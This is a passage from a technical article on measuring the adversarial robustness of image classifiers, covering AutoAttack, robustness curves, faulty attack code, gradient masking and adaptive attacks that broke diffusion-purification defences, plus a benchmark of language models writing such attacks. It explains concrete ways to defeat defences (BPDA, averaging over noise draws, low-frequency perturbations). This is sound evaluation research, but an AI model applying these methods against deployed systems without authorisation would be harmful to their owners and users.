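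The same paper ran each of the four attacks separately on a CIFAR-10 network called WideResNet-28-10, which shows how much each one contributes.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| Targeted FAB | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
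| All four in sequence | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |

On this model, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD lowered accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, or five images in 10,000. Square Attack was the weakest and needed the most forward passes. It is still worth including, because evaluators do not know in advance which defences mask their gradients.

### Combining the attacks image by image

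AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. In an invented example, a model classifies all five images correctly before the attacks.

| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
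| 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and each of four attacks fools it on a different image. Accuracy is 80% under each attack, so the average and the minimum are both 80%. But the attacks together fool the model on four of the five images, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%. Evaluators can see this only if they keep each attack's result for each image.

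For a set A of attacks, where a(xᵢ) is the altered image that attack a produces from image xᵢ, the combined accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\left[\,f(a(x_i))=y_i\,\right]$$

A white-box attacker can run every attack in private, see which one works, and use only that one. Testing a defence against every attack is therefore not too pessimistic unless the attacker is limited to a few attempts. In that case, the threat model should state the limit and the evaluator should apply the same limit to every attack.

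Worst-case accuracy depends on which attacks are in the set, and adding an attack can lower it but never raise it. Comparing a defence that faced four attacks with one that faced ten would therefore be unfair. A benchmark should run the same set on every model and report the results of any extra attacks in a separate column.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%, and it showed that several of the defences were broken.

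Some of the original papers had tried to follow the published evaluation guidelines. Croce and Hein concluded that guidelines were not enough and the field needed a test that worked without tuning. Their results cover the defences of that period and are weak evidence of how often newer papers overstate robustness, since many researchers now run AutoAttack before publication. Developers can also select the version of their defence that does best against AutoAttack, which makes a good score less informative than it was in 2020.

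### What a single budget hides

AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time, so the ranking of two defences can depend on which budget the evaluator picks. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool model A on five images are 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11, in units of 1/255, and those that fool model B are 4, 14, 16, 18 and 20. At the usual budget of 8/255, model A has a robust accuracy of 100% and model B has 80%. At 12/255, model A falls to 0% and model B stays at 80%.

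A robustness curve avoids this problem by plotting robust accuracy at every budget. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image i, the height of the curve at budget ε is the share of images with dᵢ > ε. An image that the model already misclassifies has a dᵢ of zero.

Minimum-norm attacks estimate dᵢ directly by searching for the smallest change that produces an error, rather than searching within a fixed budget. One run on each image therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. The attack may miss the smallest change, so the curve, like a single accuracy figure, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

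*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model rankings depend on the perturbation budget. It ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images each. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places between budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

Some of this movement is unsurprising, because a ranking at a very small budget is almost a ranking by clean accuracy. Changes above the usual budget are more worrying, because they mean that a leading defence may fall behind against a slightly stronger attacker. Under ℓ∞, the researchers found only one pair of models that swapped places solely above the usual budget. The standard ℓ∞ ranking therefore seems fairly stable as the budget increases, at least for these 30 models.

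The choice of norm made a larger difference. One CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes had 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget, but only 9.1% at a budget of 12 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. A model trained for ℓ1 had 35.5% accuracy on the ℓ∞ test and 52.0% on the ℓ1 test. A buyer who saw only the ℓ∞ results would choose the first model and might not learn that an attacker could defeat it by changing a few pixels a lot.

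The researchers also propose a single score for the whole curve, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they record the size of the change needed to fool the model that is hardest to fool. These sizes form the curve of an imaginary best defence. A real model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under that best curve. The model that led under ℓ∞ scored 87.7% there but 25.5% under ℓ1.

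This score removes the need to pick a budget, but because it is an average, a model that is strong at small budgets and weak at large ones can get the same score as a model with the opposite pattern. The scores also change when someone adds a defence that extends the best curve. A benchmark should therefore publish the curves, mark the standard budget on them, and treat the score as extra information.

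### Faulty attack code and unequal budgets

Standard attacks are useful only if their code works. *Evaluating the Evaluators* summarises results from AttackBench, a framework that tested 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The tests showed large differences between versions of the same attack in different software libraries.

AttackBench gives each attack an optimality score based on robustness curves. It first combines the results of all the attacks, taking the smallest successful change for each image, to produce the lowest curve anyone has found for that model. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches this one. Scionis and colleagues write the score as

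$$\text{optimality} = \frac{R-A_{\text{attack}}}{R-A_{\text{best}}}$$

A is the area under a curve. R is what that area would be if the model kept its clean accuracy up to the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero. If R is 18, the area under the lowest curve is 8, and the area under an attack's curve is 10, the attack's optimality is (18 − 10)/(18 − 8), or 80%.

In AttackBench's tests on CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% as implemented in the AdvLib library but 26% as implemented in ART. *Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes such gaps to small code details, like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A researcher who used ART's version could report an APGD evaluation in good faith and still greatly overestimate the model's robustness. Some other implementations crashed or mishandled class labels.

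Many attack papers also compare methods that use different amounts of computation. Some attacks restart many times or search for good settings internally, so they may find smaller changes only because they make more attempts. AttackBench removes this advantage by counting every forward and backward pass and stopping each attack at the same total. It also keeps the best altered image from the whole run, while many libraries return only the last one.

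The optimality score measures an attack against the lowest known curve, which comes from the attacks in the collection. If all of them miss the same weakness, an attack can score 100% and still be far from the true worst case. A high score is good evidence that an implementation works as well as its competitors, but not that the model is robust.

### Building a set of attacks for a fixed amount of computation

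Scionis and colleagues used the same score to choose sets of minimum-norm attacks. They measured computation in queries, each a forward or backward pass. Starting with no attacks, their algorithm repeatedly adds queries to whichever attack gives the largest gain in average optimality per extra query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query set gives 3,200 queries to versions of APGD and 800 to the Fast Minimum-Norm attack.

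The sets of attacks were chosen using 17 of the 30 models and tested on the other 13. Average optimality on the 13 was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17, so the sets were not merely fitted to those 17.

| Norm | New models on which the 12,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual budget | Average difference in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
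| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is therefore still slightly better for the most common test, a single ℓ∞ budget. It also takes fewer queries there, between 192 and 6,691 on the 13 new models. The minimum-norm sets are more useful when evaluators want a full curve of robust accuracy against budget, because AutoAttack needs a new run for each budget.

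The sets also let evaluators reject a weak defence early. Because more queries can only lower a curve, a new defence whose curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000 will still be below it when the test finishes. This ranking holds only for that set of attacks, because a different attack might lower the established defence's curve by more.

All the attacks in these sets rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets do not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients or contain steps without usable ones. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. A sensible combination is to run AutoAttack at the standard budget on every model and use minimum-norm attacks for the curves.

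### A cheaper test: constraint relaxation

AutoAttack can take several days on the largest models, so developers cannot run it after every change. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) proposed a faster alternative, the CR attack. It lets the altered image temporarily exceed the perturbation budget, which may uncover a route to a misclassification that a search within the budget would miss.

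The attack first runs PGD and uses the model's answer to select the most likely wrong classes. It then goes back to the original image and tries to turn the answer into each of those classes in turn. Each attempt has up to 150 steps, divided into blocks of 30. With a budget of 8/255, the first block works like this:

1. For the first 10 steps, the changes may be as large as 12/255.
2. The limit then returns to 8/255.
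3. At step 20, the attack briefly shrinks the changes to 4/255 or less, which acts as a partial restart.
4. The limit goes back to 8/255 for the rest of the block.

In the next block, the attack halves its step size and the extra allowance, so the changes may reach 10/255, then 9/255 in the block after that. After every step, the attack makes a copy of the image that stays within the real budget and checks whether the copy fools the model. It stops at the first success and returns that copy, so no adversarial example it returns exceeds the budget.

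In tests on 105 models from RobustBench, it gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 and needed far fewer passes.

| Model | AutoAttack | CR attack | AutoAttack passes, forward and backward | CR passes, forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 73.59% | 5,810 and 1,431 | 108 and 65 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 67.73% | 67.55% | 5,344 and 1,322 | 104 and 62 |
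| Top CIFAR-100 model tested | 42.67% | 42.57% | 3,351 and 844 | 119 and 71 |
| Top ImageNet model tested | 59.64% | 59.70% | 5,075 and 1,248 | 165 and 99 |

Across all 105 models, the CR attack used on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. The paper does not give running times for the CR attack, but if time falls in proportion to the number of passes, the attack would take about three hours on the first model in the table, where AutoAttack took almost five days.

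Much of the reduction in computation comes from leaving out Square Attack, which uses thousands of forward passes and adds little on adversarially trained models. A fairer comparison is with the targeted APGD attack alone. On the WideResNet-28-10, targeted APGD lowered robust accuracy to 67.78% with 1,291 passes, and the CR attack lowered it to 67.55% with 166. The CR attack was therefore slightly stronger and still used nearly eight times fewer passes.

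The gain in accuracy is small but seems systematic. On one model, the CR attack succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. The researchers reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different seeds, and it failed every time on 10 of them. Relaxing the budget accounts for only part of the method's success. Without it, accuracy on the WideResNet-94-16 rose from 73.59% to 73.71%, the same as under AutoAttack.

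The FastAT results show that the CR attack can overestimate the robust accuracy of unstable methods. On CIFAR-10, it was within 0.2 points of AutoAttack for 20 of the 21 methods, but its estimate for the unstable method ELLE was 7.31 points higher. On CIFAR-100, it overestimated another unstable method, NuAT, by 3.25 points. These gaps are far larger than the fractions of a point the CR attack usually gains, and they affect defences that particularly need a reliable test. FastAT is also not an independent check, because Pan and Yao helped to develop the CR attack too.

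Developers can therefore screen models with the CR attack and then run AutoAttack on the final version. If they run both, they should combine the results image by image, since each attack sometimes finds adversarial examples the other misses.

### When an average is the right measure

Some researchers question whether the worst case is the right thing to measure at all. A model may give the right answer for all but a tiny fraction of the allowed changes, yet robust accuracy counts that image as a complete failure. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how often the answer stays correct when the changes are random. For an image x with label y, and random changes δ of up to a size γ,

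$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\left[\,f(x+\delta)=y\,\right]$$

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for this quantity and covers 229 models trained on seven datasets. It averages the quantity over the test images that a model classifies correctly when they are unaltered. It also reports the share of those images whose probability is above a threshold, such as 99%.

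Probabilistic and adversarial robustness can differ greatly. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 had an average probabilistic robustness of 97.64% against random changes of up to 0.03 (about 8/255), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%. The changes that cause errors are so rare that random noise almost never produces them, but an attacker can find them every time by following the gradient.

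Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improves both quantities, and that it raises probabilistic robustness more than most methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, this conclusion depends on their excluding images that the model misclassifies from the start, and adversarial training produces more of these. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after a random change.

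| Training of the ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Share of all images at 0.03 | Share of all images at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

At a noise level of 0.03, adversarial training has the best probabilistic robustness but the lowest share of all images. It leads on both measures only when the noise is much larger. Zhang and colleagues defend excluding misclassified images by arguing that a model should get no credit for being consistently wrong. This is a good reason to score those images zero, as robust accuracy does, but not to exclude them.

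Training with random noise also took only 3 seconds per pass through the training data, the same as ordinary training, compared with 30 seconds for PGD adversarial training. A developer who expects only mild random noise could reasonably choose the faster method.

Probabilistic robustness is the right measure when no attacker is choosing the changes to the input. The door camera will produce grainy images at night, and its owner needs to know how often that noise makes it reject an employee. An average over random noise measures this directly, and a safety requirement can set a maximum failure rate. But the noise in the test has to resemble the noise in use. Independent random shifts in each pixel are a poor model of fog or a dirty lens, which affect many neighbouring pixels together.

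Probabilistic robustness is the wrong measure when someone is trying to cause an error. An attacker does not choose perturbations at random, so even a one-in-a-million weakness matters if they can find it. A benchmark of adversarial defences should rank models by worst-case accuracy, and may report probabilistic robustness in a separate column for errors that occur by accident.

### What a paper should report about its attacks

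A reader should be able to repeat the attack and work out how strong it was. At a minimum, a paper should give:

1. The norm, the budget, and what the attacker knows about the model.
2. The name and version of each attack and of the software library, with any changes to the default settings. "PGD" alone is not enough, because the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts all affect the result.
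3. The number of forward and backward passes per image, along with the hardware and running time.
4. The number of test images, how the researchers chose them, and the random seeds. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000 images.
5. Clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and the worst case for each image over all attacks.
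6. The denominator of any attack success rate.
7. A robustness curve, or at least the accuracy at several budgets on both sides of the standard one.

Researchers should also publish the altered images and a file listing which attacks succeeded on each image. Anyone who later develops a new attack can then run it on the images on which every earlier attack failed and update the worst-case accuracy without repeating the whole evaluation.

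## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

A defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks without being robust. Developers who publish whichever version scores best under AutoAttack may be choosing one that only stops AutoAttack from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

The usual obstacle is gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it classifies the image. Raising a value from 100 to 101 has no effect because both round to 96, so the gradient is zero. But raising it from 100 to 108, which a budget of 8/255 allows, changes the rounded value to 112. Enough of these jumps could still change the classification from "cat" to "dog".

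The evaluator bases an adaptive attack on how the defence works. Here, they could keep the rounding when running the model but leave it out when computing the gradient, which gives PGD an approximate direction. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack that removed MeanSparse's apparent gain on RobustBench used a similar idea.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

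A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because it uses less information. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues saw this in the model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack, the only part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, lowered its accuracy to more than 10 points below the level the gradient-based attacks had reached.

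Croce and colleagues then added a reliability flag to AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks. That is more than 20 images in a test set of 10,000. On the WideResNet-28-10 in the previous section, Square Attack lowered accuracy by far too little to trigger the warning. When they published their paper, only one leaderboard entry had the flag. AutoAttack also warns users when a model breaks one of RobustBench's restrictions, for example by giving random answers.

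A result can be unreliable even without a warning. A defence that obstructs both gradients and random search would not trigger one, because Square Attack would fail too.

High accuracy at a very large budget is another warning sign, and checking for it takes one extra run. At DEEPSEC's budget of 0.5, an attack can turn every picture the same solid grey, so a classifier can be right at most 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally sized classes. If a model still has 40% accuracy at that budget, the attack is not working, and the accuracy measured with it at 8/255 is unreliable too.

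Evaluators should also increase the number of steps and restarts. A large fall in accuracy shows that the original search was too short, as happened with extra Square Attack restarts on the model above. Stable accuracy is much weaker evidence that the attack was strong enough. For example, more PGD steps barely changed SSAT's accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered it sharply.

### Two rounds of broken defences

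*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. It credits a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with breaking eight defences, and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues with breaking thirteen.

The 2020 results are more worrying because adaptive attacks were by then an accepted part of testing. According to Croce and colleagues, several developers had tried to attack their own defences adaptively, yet new attacks still broke many of the defences. Developers who expect a defence to work may stop when their first attack fails, while an evaluator who wants to break it has a reason to continue.

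But outsiders have little reason to spend that time on a single defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that academics don't usually count breaking one defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to target many at once. A defence with an unusual design may therefore remain unbroken because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

### A recent case: diffusion purification

Diffusion purification shows how much a careful adaptive test can change a result. A diffusion model is a neural network that developers train to remove noise from images. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses one in three steps:

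1. It adds random noise to the input image.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise a little at a time, in about 100 steps on CIFAR-10.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

For an image x and random noise z, the first step gives

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original image remains. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model is meant to turn the result back into a natural image, which the classifier should label correctly.

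Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the second half of this argument. The diffusion model is a neural network with exploitable errors, and its output depends on the input. An attacker with accurate gradients can therefore make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

#### Errors in the gradients

Accurate gradients were hard to get. Software normally stores every intermediate result to compute the gradient, and doing so for a hundred passes through a diffusion model takes more memory than most machines have. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that most purification papers treated BPDA, which needs no gradients from the purifier, as the strongest white-box attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed AutoAttack's failure against these defences to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) still judged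 the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

One way to save memory is checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when it is needed. Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. Three of the faults show how easily an evaluator can go wrong:

1. A popular software library stores the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the code that recomputes the step. The rounding errors build up over 100 steps. On one test image at DiffPure's usual setting, the error was as large as the correct gradient.
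2. Because the noise is random, evaluators have to average the gradient over several draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier papers typically used 10 to 20 draws, but the gradient continued to become more stable up to about 64.
3. GDMP, a related defence, uses the original input to guide each denoising step. The input therefore affects the answer by two routes, and standard software ignores the guidance route unless the evaluator changes its settings. On one image, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.

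A simple numerical check can expose such faults. The evaluator holds the random noise fixed, changes the input slightly, and compares the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts.

#### Errors in handling randomness

Most earlier tests purified the final adversarial image once and checked whether the classifier was right. But the same image can fool the classifier after one purification and fail after the next. If an image fools the classifier 20% of the time, a single test would count it as robust 80% of the time, although an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The door camera would give an attacker a new attempt with every frame.

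In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified this gap and proposed a stricter rule, which counts an image as robust only if the classifier correctly labels all of its purified copies (typically ten). The rule suits systems that let an attacker retry. It is somewhat too strict for systems that block people after ten attempts, because the test checks ten copies after every step of the attack and stops at the first error. Over 100 steps, the classifier may have to label up to 1,000 purified copies correctly.

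#### Accuracy before and after

Kassis and colleagues repeated earlier tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with corrected gradients.

| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy in earlier work | Accuracy with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One purification | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| All 20 purifications of the final image must be correct | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| Ten purifications at each step, DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
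| Ten purifications at each step, DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| Ten purifications at each step, standard attack | 36.91% | 17.19% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of the corrected gradients, because the earlier figure comes from PGD and the new one from AutoAttack. The DiffAttack and DiffHammer rows are better comparisons, since each uses the same attack method before and after. Accuracy fell by more than half in both.

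The results come from only 256 images and have no error bars. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for this sample size is about 3 points. The 14-point fall in the first row is therefore too large to be due to chance, but GDMP's fall on the same test, from 24.53% to 19.53%, could be.

MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, did much worse. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no useful gradient to follow. The original paper reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when every purified copy had to be classified correctly. The original figure should have raised suspicion, because the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 reach only about 75% under AutoAttack.

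A defence can also classify several purified copies of an input and choose the most common label. With ten copies, this majority vote raised DiffPure's accuracy under the standard attack from 17.19% to 39.45%, but it multiplies the computation required, which is already high.

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so that random noise is less likely to hide them. Against a majority vote of 128 copies, it reduced DiffPure to at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP to at most 0.39%. The attack limits changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, instead of the ℓ∞ budget. A benchmark should report the result in a separate column because the threat model is different.

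*TARO* (2026) found that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under the same low-frequency attack, while its own new purifier did better. It also tested the new purifier with adversarial examples made on one of those two, which is a weak test. Given the poor record of developers' own evaluations, an outside team should attack the new purifier before anyone ranks it.

### Model transfer among robust models

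Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that attacks transferring between models become a greater risk when developers train models towards similar kinds of robustness. An attack that defeats one defence may also defeat others of the same type.

One study tested four adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench with different architectures, using 500 ImageNet-style images. It ran PGD on one classifier, then gave the altered images to the other three. At a budget of 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, the attack fooled the other classifiers on an average of 5.8% of images, compared with 37.2% at 16/255.

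The percentage at 4/255 looks small partly because even direct attacks usually fail on these models. A direct PGD attack succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, depending on the model. For each pair of models, the transferred attack succeeded on 10% to 32% as many images as the direct attack on the same target. An attacker without access to the target would therefore lose most, but not all, of the attack's power.

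Transfer among undefended models depended even more on the protocol. Wang and colleagues built OPS, the strongest of the specialised transfer attacks, on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested it on three other ordinary networks. It had the following average success rates.

| Attacker's goal | Budget | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 14.3% |
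| One chosen wrong label | 16/255 | 11.7% |
| One chosen wrong label | 4/255 | 0.3% |

The researchers argue that the common test in the first row overestimates shared weaknesses, because a large change can damage an image enough to confuse many unrelated models. Transfer rates also depend on the source model. At 16/255, PGD transferred for 6.2% of images when the source was the ordinary ResNet-50, but for 78.5% when it was an adversarially trained Swin-B network.

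That last result conflicts with Croce and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transferred poorly from robust models to ordinary ones and well in the other direction. In Wang and colleagues' test at 4/255, PGD examples transferred from a robust ResNet-50 to an ordinary one succeeded on 5.6% of images, compared with 0.4% in the other direction. Croce and colleagues worked mostly with CIFAR-10 models, so the difference in images and networks may explain part of the disagreement, but it is still unsettled which direction transfers better.

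#### The 80.4% figure for purifiers

Wang and colleagues' main result, an average transfer success of 80.4% at 4/255, applies only to purifiers. They built the attack on a fast diffusion purifier and tested it on eight others, ranging from a simple blur to recent diffusion methods. The average also includes a classifier with no purifier. Without that classifier, the average is 79.5%, and for the five diffusion purifiers alone it is 72.6%.

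All the purifiers passed their images to the same undefended ResNet-50, which the attacker also used to build the attack. A company with a private purifier would probably have its own classifier too, so the real risk may be lower. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier isn't enough to make attacks transfer. When they built the attack on a simple averaging filter instead, success against DiffPure fell from 63.6% to 7.4%, even though the classifier stayed the same. This is good evidence that similar purifiers share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work if the classifier changed as well.

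Some of the successes may also be errors that would have happened without an attack. The researchers say they used only images that every system had classified correctly, but they report clean accuracy between 87.0% and 97.8% for the purifiers. If those figures describe the same images, up to 13% were misclassified before any attack with the least accurate purifier.

#### What this means for a leaderboard

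The leading RobustBench entries are variants of adversarial training, and the top ten CIFAR-10 models all use synthetic images. Ninety entries this similar are not independent evidence that AutoAttack is reliable. If they share a weakness that its four attacks miss, every score is too high, and this may be hard to see from the ranking because the models look consistent with each other.

When someone finds a better attack on one leaderboard entry, the maintainers should run it on every entry with a similar design, as the three MeanSparse results suggest. They can also store adversarial examples made against existing entries and test each new model on them, which takes only one forward pass per image. If the stored examples fool the model on images where the direct attack failed, the direct attack needs improving.

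Buyers should be careful about combining similar models, because one altered image may fool several of them. For example, a system that switches at random between three adversarially trained networks offers less protection than three independent defences would. A table showing how often images that fool one leading entry also fool another would help buyers choose models that fail on different images.

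### Making adaptive tests comparable

Adaptive attacks give more reliable results than a fixed test, but they make defences harder to compare. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and only an afternoon attacking another, the second may rank higher only because its evaluators stopped earlier. A fixed test puts the same effort into attacking every defence, but it favours any defence that happens to obstruct its particular attacks.

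RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack as a minimum and also accepts attacks from anyone, so later attacks can correct a score that was too high. However, these outside attacks are uneven, because researchers are more likely to attack a famous model than a low-ranked one. An earlier site, RobustML, had no standard attack and relied entirely on outside submissions, which, according to Croce and colleagues, did not arrive often enough.

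Another option is to give each defence the same amount of expert time, for example five working days, and a fixed amount of computation. This makes the comparison fairer and ensures that someone examines the less popular entries. However, testing the 98 CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench this way would take 490 working days, or about two years for one person. Some defences also take longer to test than others. An evaluator might break a rounding defence in an hour but spend the whole week getting correct gradients from a purifier. The purifier would then look stronger because its code is harder to analyse.

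The results also depend on the evaluator's skill. Benchmark organisers could test this by including a few defences with known weaknesses among the real ones, without telling evaluators which they are. If a team misses most of the known weaknesses, its failure to break other defences is weak evidence that those defences are robust.

### Automated attackers

An automated attacker could offer the benefits of both approaches. The same program, with the same instructions and spending limit, would study each defence and write an attack for it. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do this.

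Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 research papers and used classifiers and manual checks to find 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. They were left with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness, for a total of 75.

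For each defence, the language model can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the defended model, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must alter the images within the budget and return them. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the attack. On the unaltered images, average accuracy is 85.8%. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy below half of the defence's clean accuracy.

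General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built a specialised agent that divides the work into four stages: running the defence correctly, obtaining useful gradients, making a one-step attack, and extending it to many steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model completed at each stage.

| Language model | Runs the defence | Useful gradients | One-step attack | Many-step attack | Average accuracy left |
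|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, successfully attacking 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. It failed to get 20 of them running in the required form, so old or complicated code caused much of the difficulty. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

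The simplified defences were much easier to break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75%), but only 6 of the real ones according to the table, or 9 according to another part of the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the simplified defences. An automated attacker's results on clean exercises are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on research code.

These scores are from early 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming. Carlini and colleagues noted that accuracy on a benchmark of software repairs had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Their results are a baseline, and anyone planning to use an automated attacker should first measure a current model on the same defences. Some of the defences have published attacks, which a newer model may have seen in training. In the original tests, however, giving the models the attack paper did not significantly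 improve their results.

The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a benchmark could afford to run one several times on every entry. A successful attack is as convincing as one by a human expert, because anyone can check the altered images. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, especially if the agent never got the code to run. The benchmark should publish the stage each attempt reached and require developers to supply a working model in current software. Otherwise, defences with obsolete code could gain an advantage.

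The "half of clean accuracy" rule is also too coarse for ranking strong defences. A model with 94% clean accuracy would count as unbroken whether its accuracy under attack was 74% or 50%, so a ranking has to use the accuracy itself.

The remedies work best together. A benchmark should test every entry with AutoAttack and an automated attacker. Human experts should spend a fixed amount of time attacking the highest-ranked entries, any entry with a warning sign, and every defence that uses randomness or has no usable gradients. The benchmark should keep accepting outside attacks after publication and list their dates and results in a separate column.

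### When to stop and what to record

An adaptive evaluation could continue forever, because a better attack might always exist. Benchmark designers should therefore set a stopping rule before the evaluation starts.

Evaluators can stop early if accuracy under attack falls below that of a plain adversarially trained model with the same network and data. More attacks can only lower the result, so there is no longer any evidence that the defence improves on the simpler method. Otherwise, they should continue until they meet all of these conditions:

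1. The gradient passes the numerical check, and the attack reduces accuracy to chance level or below when the budget is large enough to turn every image grey.
2. Black-box attacks and stored examples from other models lower accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks, the same limit as AutoAttack's flag.
3. Doubling the steps, the restarts and, for random defences, the number of noise draws lowers accuracy by less than 0.5 points.
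4. The evaluators have designed at least one attack for each part of the defence that could obstruct gradients, and someone outside the development team has checked the code.
5. The last two new ideas for an attack lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 points in total.

The 0.5-point limits are a matter of judgement, and a benchmark with closely ranked entries may need stricter ones. If the agreed time runs out before the limits are met, its organisers should publish the lowest accuracy found, mark it as provisional and leave the defence unranked.

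Evaluators should leave a record that allows someone else to continue from the same point. Besides the attack settings and altered images, it should contain:

1. A list of the defence's parts, with an explanation of how the attack handles each one.
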